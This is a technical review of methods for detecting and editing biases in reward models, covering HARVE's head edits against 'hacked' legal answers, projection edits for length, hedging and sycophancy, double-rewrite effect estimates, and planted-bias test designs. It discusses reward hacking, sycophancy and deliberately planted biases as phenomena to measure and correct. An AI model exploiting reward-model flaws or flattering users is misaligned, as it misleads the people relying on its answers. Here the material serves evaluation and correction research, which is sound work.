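*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the heads of reward models without training. The aim is to correct models that prefer "hacked" responses, which look as good as the right answer but contain a flaw. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs. For 784 of them, lawyers wrote or revised good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one type of flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing element of a legal test, or the removal of caveats like "generally". The rewrites average 1% longer than the originals. The other 419 pairs come from the existing benchmark LLMBar.

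For each reward model, the researchers picked the three or four types of legal flaw on which it did worst in the training set. Within each type, they kept only the pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher. From these pairs they computed a concept direction for each type, pointing from good answers to flawed ones. If $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the new head is

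$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the head ignores these directions completely. With a larger $\alpha$, it reverses its preference, because its component along them becomes $(1 - \alpha)Pw$. All eight models ended up with an $\alpha$ above 1. The table gives the changes in percentage points, calculated from the scores before and after the edit:

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted flaws | All other flaws | Style-over-substance category | RM-Bench Hard |
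|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | +4.4 | 0.0 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | −1.6 | −4.7 | +6.5 |
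| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | −1.9 | −4.7 | +1.1 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted flaws, although the gains in the table average 24.0. Either figure is a large improvement on new questions for an edit that uses only about nine pairs per flaw.

Accuracy on the other flaws fell for three of the eight models, although the paper also reports that it rose for all eight. It did rise for all eight in a separate ablation. The baseline there was about 90% instead of 80%, probably because that test left out the LLMBar pairs.

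The style-over-substance category consists of LLMBar pairs in which polished writing hides an error. An edit that made the head rely less on polish should raise accuracy on these pairs, but accuracy fell for four models and stayed the same for one, with an average drop of 1.1 points. Some of these changes are tiny (half a point is one pair out of 193), so the results are stronger evidence that the edit didn't help than that it did harm.

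The gains on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the richer style, look more encouraging. But a head that had started to penalise rich style would also gain on Hard, which is a real possibility with $\alpha$ above 1. Results for the Easy and Normal splits would show whether this had happened, but the evaluation covers only Hard. The researchers also considered RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't a fully independent test.

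HARVE beat fine-tuning by 13.7 points on targeted flaws, according to the paper. But the fine-tuning was light, with roughly 120 to 180 small updates, and it left the head frozen. Comparing HARVE with a head retrained on the same pairs would be more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues used head retraining for images.

### Directions chosen from the model's mistakes

A concept direction's cosine with $w$ has the same sign as the average score gap between the examples it came from. HARVE selects only pairs where the model scored the flawed answer higher, so all its directions must have a positive cosine with $w$. Liu and colleagues report that the average cosine rose from −0.05 with all pairs to +0.24 with the selected ones. They take this as a sign that the selected pairs better isolate what the model rewards when it prefers a hacked response.

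The cosine would also have risen if the differences had been pure noise. If they were random vectors in 100 dimensions, averaging nine that happened to point towards $w$ would give a cosine of about 0.23. With 4,096 equally varied dimensions it would be only about 0.04, but differences between similar texts may well vary in far fewer directions. The GRM model gives better evidence because it preferred the flawed answer in all 20 training pairs with missing caveats. Its cosine was still 0.33, and this result involved no selection.

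The edit is also certain to work on average for the pairs it came from. If $v$ is one of the directions, then

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)\, w \cdot v$$

which is negative when $\alpha$ is above 1. The average gap on those pairs therefore changes sign. Only the results on new pairs are real evidence. They show that the directions generalise, though not exactly what they represent. GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed legal answers, so a direction could partly capture its wording. Having it rewrite good answers without adding a flaw would provide a useful control. Its wording can't explain everything, since accuracy on LLMBar's off-topic answers rose by 5.7 points on average.

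Most of the flaws, such as an invented case or a missing legal element, also change an answer's content. Only "legalese padding", which adds jargon but keeps the legal conclusion, is close to purely stylistic. So when HARVE reverses the head's preference on a direction for missing elements, it may be adding a penalty for bad content rather than removing a reward for style.

### Is hacking partly style?

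To find out how much of each hacking direction is style, Liu and colleagues took good answers from categories that the edit didn't target. They subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter and called the result the style direction. Its cosine with the hacking directions averages 0.40. They then edited the heads using only the style direction, only the remainder of each hacking direction, or the full hacking directions:

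| Removed from the head | Average change on targeted flaws |
|---|---|
| Style direction | −0.81 points |
| Remainder | +5.32 points |
| Full hacking directions | +16.67 points |

The −0.81 depends heavily on one model, the smaller InternLM2, which lost 15.36 points. The other seven gained 1.3 points on average.

The style direction may contain a lot of content, because long and short answers to different questions differ in topic, difficulty and the number of points they make. Liu and colleagues argue that the direction captures style rather than length, because a pair's position along it correlates only weakly (0.20) with the difference in token count. But they had matched the pairs for length, and a correlation is usually weak when one of the variables barely varies. The missing-caveat pairs are better evidence for their claim, because the two answers are almost equally long and the cosine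 with the style direction is still as high as 0.59 for some models.

The matching also makes the style edit a poor test of whether the head relies on style. If two answers have the same style, removing style from the head can't change which one scores higher, however much weight the head gives style.

Since the full edit gains much more than the two parts combined, Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from "jointly interacting residual-stream directions". A purely linear calculation can give the same result. Take one hacking direction $v = as + bu$, where $s$ is the style direction, $u$ is the remainder scaled to length 1, the two are at right angles, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Let $\Delta h$ be the flawed answer's hidden state minus the good one's. Removing $v$ from the head lowers the flawed answer's lead by

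$$(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta h) = a^2 (w \cdot s)(s \cdot \Delta h) + b^2 (w \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta h) + ab\big[(w \cdot s)(u \cdot \Delta h) + (w \cdot u)(s \cdot \Delta h)\big]$$

Removing $s$ alone lowers it by $(w \cdot s)(s \cdot \Delta h)$, and removing $u$ alone lowers it by $(w \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta h)$. The cross terms in the square brackets appear only when the edit removes $v$ as a whole.

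For example, let $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, and suppose the head's weight is 3 on $s$ and 1 on $u$. Two answers have the same style, but the flawed one is 1 higher along $u$, which might represent missing caveats. This gives it a lead of 1, and other features add 0.5, so it wins by 1.5.

| Removed from the head | Flawed answer's lead | New weight on $s$ | New weight on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
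| $s$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $u$ | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| $v$ | −0.58 | 1.44 | −1.08 |

Only removing $v$ fixes the ranking, although every step is linear. The cross terms contribute $0.48 \times 3 = 1.44$ of the 2.08-point change. In the last row, the edited head still has almost half its original weight on style, but it ranks the pair correctly because it now penalises missing caveats, which the original head rewarded.

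The published results fit this explanation fairly well. The cross terms have a factor of $ab$, so they should matter more when the hacking directions overlap more with style. For the larger InternLM2, with a mean cosine of 0.17, the separate gains add up to 8.70 points and the full edit gains 8.68. For the smaller InternLM2, with a cosine of 0.65, the separate changes add up to −11.43 and the full edit gains 19.64. Across the eight models, the cosine has a correlation of 0.79 with the excess of the full edit's gain over the sum of the separate changes. Eight models are too few to prove much, and accuracy can also produce an excess without any cross terms. For example, if the wrong response leads by 1.5 and two edits each cut that lead by 1, the ranking is corrected only when both are applied.

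### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues make a similar edit, but change the hidden state instead of the head. They compute a concept direction $p$ for the bias and subtract the hidden state's component along it. When the head is linear, this is the same as HARVE's edit with one direction and $\alpha = 1$:

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

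For length, $p$ comes from padded and concise versions of the same correct maths solution, so it is much closer to a pure style direction than HARVE's. The table shows how often a correct solution beat a wrong one:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
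| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The edit nearly closes the gap for four models and slightly narrows it for the fifth. Without the length direction, the DeBERTa model performs close to chance, so length explains almost all of its apparent success on padded solutions.

The correction also carries over to new prompts. When each model chose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths problems. Accuracy on the maths problems rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. Fein and colleagues also tested an existing method that removes the correlation between reward and length across pooled prompts. On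 general requests, it reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but left an average correlation of 0.116 within prompts. ODIN's pooled length loss has the same weakness.

The edit also reduces the effect of hedging on accuracy. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. But the models also became less likely to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, as they should. On questions from PlausibleQA, a trivia dataset, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version 98.8% of the time when it could identify the right answer and 87.2% when it couldn't. These figures fell to 74.3% and 23.1%. The edit removed a general penalty on hedging and left a preference that depends much more on whether the model can identify the right answer. The hidden state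 must therefore contain some information about the combination of hedging and correctness, which is needed to rank answers well.

An edit that is too strong can destroy such information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the preferred label tracked correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$ but dropped to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. Results for the position of an answer in a list improved greatly for the DeBERTa model but hardly at all for some others.

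The edit reduced sycophancy, but it also made the model accept fewer correct suggestions. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question and removed a direction for agreeing with it. On BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted 36.5% of wrong suggestions on questions it could otherwise answer, and the edit cut this to 16.0%. On questions it would otherwise get wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model uses the same direction for agreement whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it reduces both kinds of agreement.

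Fein and colleagues also classify the preference for particular language models' styles as resistant, but the evidence is less direct. They report correlations between reward and style, and they test how well a linear classifier separates the relevant groups of responses before and after removing one direction. After removal, the average AUC for model style is 0.55, closer to chance than the 0.63 for length, so model style looks at least as removable as length by this test. Measuring rewards after an edit would provide better evidence.

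### What a successful edit proves

If editing the head improves accuracy while the layers below stay fixed, the hidden state must already have contained enough information for a better ranking, and the old head didn't make good use of it on the test pairs. But better accuracy alone doesn't show how the edit worked. It may have removed a reward for style, cancelled style that earlier layers had mixed into content, or penalised errors that the old head ignored or rewarded.

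The effect of a head edit on a pair of responses can also be calculated from $w$, the edited direction and the two hidden states, so we learn nothing new about the original head by making the edit. If two responses differ only in style, their original scores already show how much the model relies on that difference. An edit can add evidence that one direction accounts for the same bias across many texts. The length experiment provides this evidence, because its direction comes from padded versions of the same solutions and the correction also works on new prompts. HARVE provides it for certain legal flaws, but not for style.

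A failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores style. The direction may be wrong, or the hidden state may store style and content in a single dimension, as with Markdown and worked steps in the earlier example. In that case, no change to the head can separate them.

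## Checking a readout against controlled rewrites

If two versions of a response differ only in style, the difference between their scores directly measures how much the model relies on style. Researchers can measure reliance on content by changing a single word to make a true answer false and seeing how far the score falls. Neither method uses the head's weights, so researchers can use both measurements to check what a readout predicts.

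### The average effect

One pair shows the effect on one response. For a whole dataset, let $y(1)$ be a response to prompt $x$ with some property, such as Markdown, and $y(0)$ the same response without it. The average effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

The measured effect of a style change can depend on which responses go into the average. Removing Markdown from long explanations may lower their scores a lot, even if adding it to one-line replies doesn't raise theirs.

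A readout predicts the effect without any rewriting. If the features labelled "Markdown" contribute 0.6 to a response's score, then taking the Markdown out should lower the score by 0.6. Here is how that might turn out for four responses, with invented numbers and a weight of 0.3 on a single Markdown feature:

| Response | Activation | Predicted effect | Score with Markdown | Score without | Measured effect |
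|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The average effect is 0.2, but the readout predicts 0.6 and has the wrong sign for response 2. The readout is too high by exactly 0.4 every time, so the predictions and measurements still have a correlation of 1, and reporting only the correlation would hide the error. A constant error of this size would happen if Markdown also lowered some other feature by an amount worth 0.4 points.

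The prediction also has to use only one version of the response. If it used the hidden states from both, $w \cdot (h(1) - h(0))$ would equal the measured change by arithmetic, and the check would be circular.

### Rewriting twice

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers have a language model write them, with an instruction such as "make this review negative and change nothing else". The model usually changes something else anyway. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the typos.

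Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a simple correction, which is to rewrite the rewrite. Write $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite that adds the property and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that removes it. For a response that starts with the property, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for one that starts without it,

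$$\delta = r\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Averaging $\delta$ over the dataset gives the estimate of $\tau$. The original never enters the comparison, so both texts have had their typos fixed.

The researchers tested this on a property that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then scored everything with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again, also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Across the dataset, the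 double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. The single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both showed a penalty for starting with a vowel that grew with the number of typos.

In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. They varied how strongly length correlated with positive sentiment in a set of 9,374 reviews. The effect estimated by plain comparison closely followed that correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

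### What a second rewrite can't fix

The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. It also assumes that they add to the score separately from the property itself. Suppose the side effects are worth $e_1$ on average when the rewriter adds the property and $e_0$ when it removes it. Then the average of $\delta$ is

$$\tau + (e_1 - e_0)$$

The effect of typo correction cancels out because rewrites in both directions correct typos. The effect of length is much harder to isolate, because a model told to lengthen a text tends to add facts and a model told to shorten one tends to drop them. If padding alone lowers the score by 0.3 but the added facts raise it by 0.5, the estimate is +0.2, which looks like a reward for length.

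Rewrites meant to change only length can also change content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to build test pairs for length and four other properties. In its sample pair for length, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds mentions of jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Much of the extra text is padding, but some is new information.

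Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison suggests. One of their main conclusions is that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may be right for those models, but the padding test by Fein and colleagues shows that it isn't right in general.

The additivity assumption fails when properties interact. For example, the effect of hedging should depend on whether the answer is correct. If the rewriter also corrects mistakes while adding a hedge, both rewritten versions are correct, and the estimate describes the effect of hedging on correct answers, even if most of the originals were wrong.

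### Later studies that use rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, and three language models acting as judges. They also had people judge 100 pairs for each property. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so people and reward models disagreed least on this property. They disagreed on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, though vagueness isn't really style, because a vague answer makes fewer specific claims. Across the five properties, having more of the property correlated on average +0.36 with a reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's.

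These figures show how often one version scores higher than the other, but not by how much. A property could raise the score slightly in 60% of pairs, lower it a lot in the other 40%, and have a negative average effect. A readout predicts the size of an effect, so the score differences are more useful for checking it.

A test can also start from an explanation instead of a fixed list of properties. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why one response scored higher than another. To test each explanation, a second model added the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed only if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on the results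 of such tests reached 38 to 48%.

Each comparison uses only one rewrite, but requiring success in both directions gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. If rewriting tidies any text and so raises its score, an irrelevant behaviour may pass the test that adds it but will tend to fail the test that removes it. The low pass rate is also a reason for caution about feature labels, which usually come from a language model reading examples in much the same way.

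### The Personalized RewardBench checks

Controlled rewrites can also test a benchmark. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met a particular user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. They wanted to ensure that a reward model couldn't identify the right answer from style alone.

They trained simple classifiers on style and nothing else. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". Another used token count, sentence length, sentence count, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Accuracy ranged from 61.4 to 65.0% across the three subject areas. They then had another language model paraphrase every response, keeping the meaning but varying vocabulary and sentence structure, and rescored the results with six reward models:

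| Reward model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

Accuracy changes by at most 2.1 points, so success on this benchmark doesn't depend much on exact wording. Ma and colleagues also conclude that reward models don't rely on superficial cues here, but the classifier results make that hard to accept in full. Both classifiers average about 64%, better than three of the six reward models on the original text. Training on the benchmark's own labels gave them an advantage, but style clearly carries some information about the right answer. Human raters also scored the rejected answers slightly lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, by 0.27 to 0.67 on a five-point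 scale, so general quality gives a further clue.

The paraphrase figures don't match the main results, which give the 8B Skywork model an average of 68.5%, not 62.0%, so the two tests can't have used identical data and settings. Accuracy can also stay the same while the model's preferences on individual pairs change. If paraphrasing turned 10% of pairs from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the table would show the same accuracy.

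Even a benchmark with no usable style cues would not show how much any one model relies on style, because a preference for a style cancels out when both answers in a pair share it. For example, the 8B Skywork model's accuracy hardly changes here, yet Fein and colleagues found that it penalises padding.

Other benchmarks have much stronger cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict the preferred response in RewardBench 2. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predict it with an odds ratio of 161. Markdown headers are also predictive in the factuality subset. These results, too, describe the data, since the search didn't involve a reward model.

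### Reward models with a planted bias

The most convincing check would use a reward model with a known, deliberately planted bias. A literature search in October 2026 found no study that scores a head readout against a planted style bias.

Two related studies test what reward models have learned, but neither reads the head. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a planted shortcut unrelated to style. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods. In training, four of the five always come from one category, such as fruit, so "not a fruit" works as well as the intended rule. On other categories, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was often no better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned the shortcut. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose possible biases and then test them.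 Nadaf suggests training a reward model with one quality left out of its evaluation, to see whether the library can predict which quality a chatbot will later neglect, but hasn't run the experiment.

A planted test of a readout wouldn't be hard to set up. Take responses with known correctness $C$ and Markdown $M$, each 0 or 1, and generate the preferences from a formula:

$$r^* = 2C + 0.5M$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a correct plain answer then beats a wrong one in Markdown with probability $\sigma(2 - 0.5) = 0.82$. A correct answer in Markdown beats a correct plain one with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly must give Markdown an effect of 0.5. A real one won't fit perfectly, so measuring what it learned would still require rewrites. A second version could set the coefficient on $M$ to zero but make Markdown more common in correct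 answers. The true effect of style would then be zero, and any other readout would reflect the correlation between Markdown and correctness.

The experiment would need a control model trained from the same base without the planted preference, because *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that some biases come from the base model. It should also use more than one training method, because a readout that succeeds on one planted model could fail on another with the same bias. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training method affects the conclusions drawn from interpretability tests on language models with planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that such conclusions depend strongly on the training method.

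### A test procedure

For an ordinary reward model, a reasonable test would go in this order:

1. **Label the features.** Collect one set of rewrites that change only style and another that change only content. Call a feature stylistic if its activation changes in the first set but not the second, and contentful if the reverse is true. Put features that respond to both in a separate mixed group, and fix the labels before going on.

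2. **Compute the contributions.** Take new responses and multiply each feature's activation by its weight in the head, including the gains from the final normalisation step. Keep the contribution of anything the features don't reconstruct as a separate, unlabelled term.

3. **Predict the effect of held-out rewrites.** For each new response, add up the contributions of the features that the rewrite should remove, and record the total before scoring the version without them. Make separate predictions for content, such as how far the score should fall when the answer becomes false.

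4. **Compare.** Measure the effects with double rewrites, using the rewritten version that has the property for the prediction as well. Report the average error and how often the sign is wrong, along with the correlation. Then compare the readout with a flat guess, the average effect in the labelling set. In the four-response example, a flat guess of 0.2 would be off by 0.15 on average, while the readout is off by 0.4. A readout that can't beat the flat guess has added nothing to the rewrites.

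5. **Repeat on a shifted dataset.** *BiasReducer* (2026), which describes another method for editing reward heads, notes that the attributes that matter to a reward model vary from one dataset to the next. Move from chat to maths, or resample the responses so that Markdown is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, and keep the labels and weights as they were. If the errors grow, the readout depended on a correlation in the first dataset.
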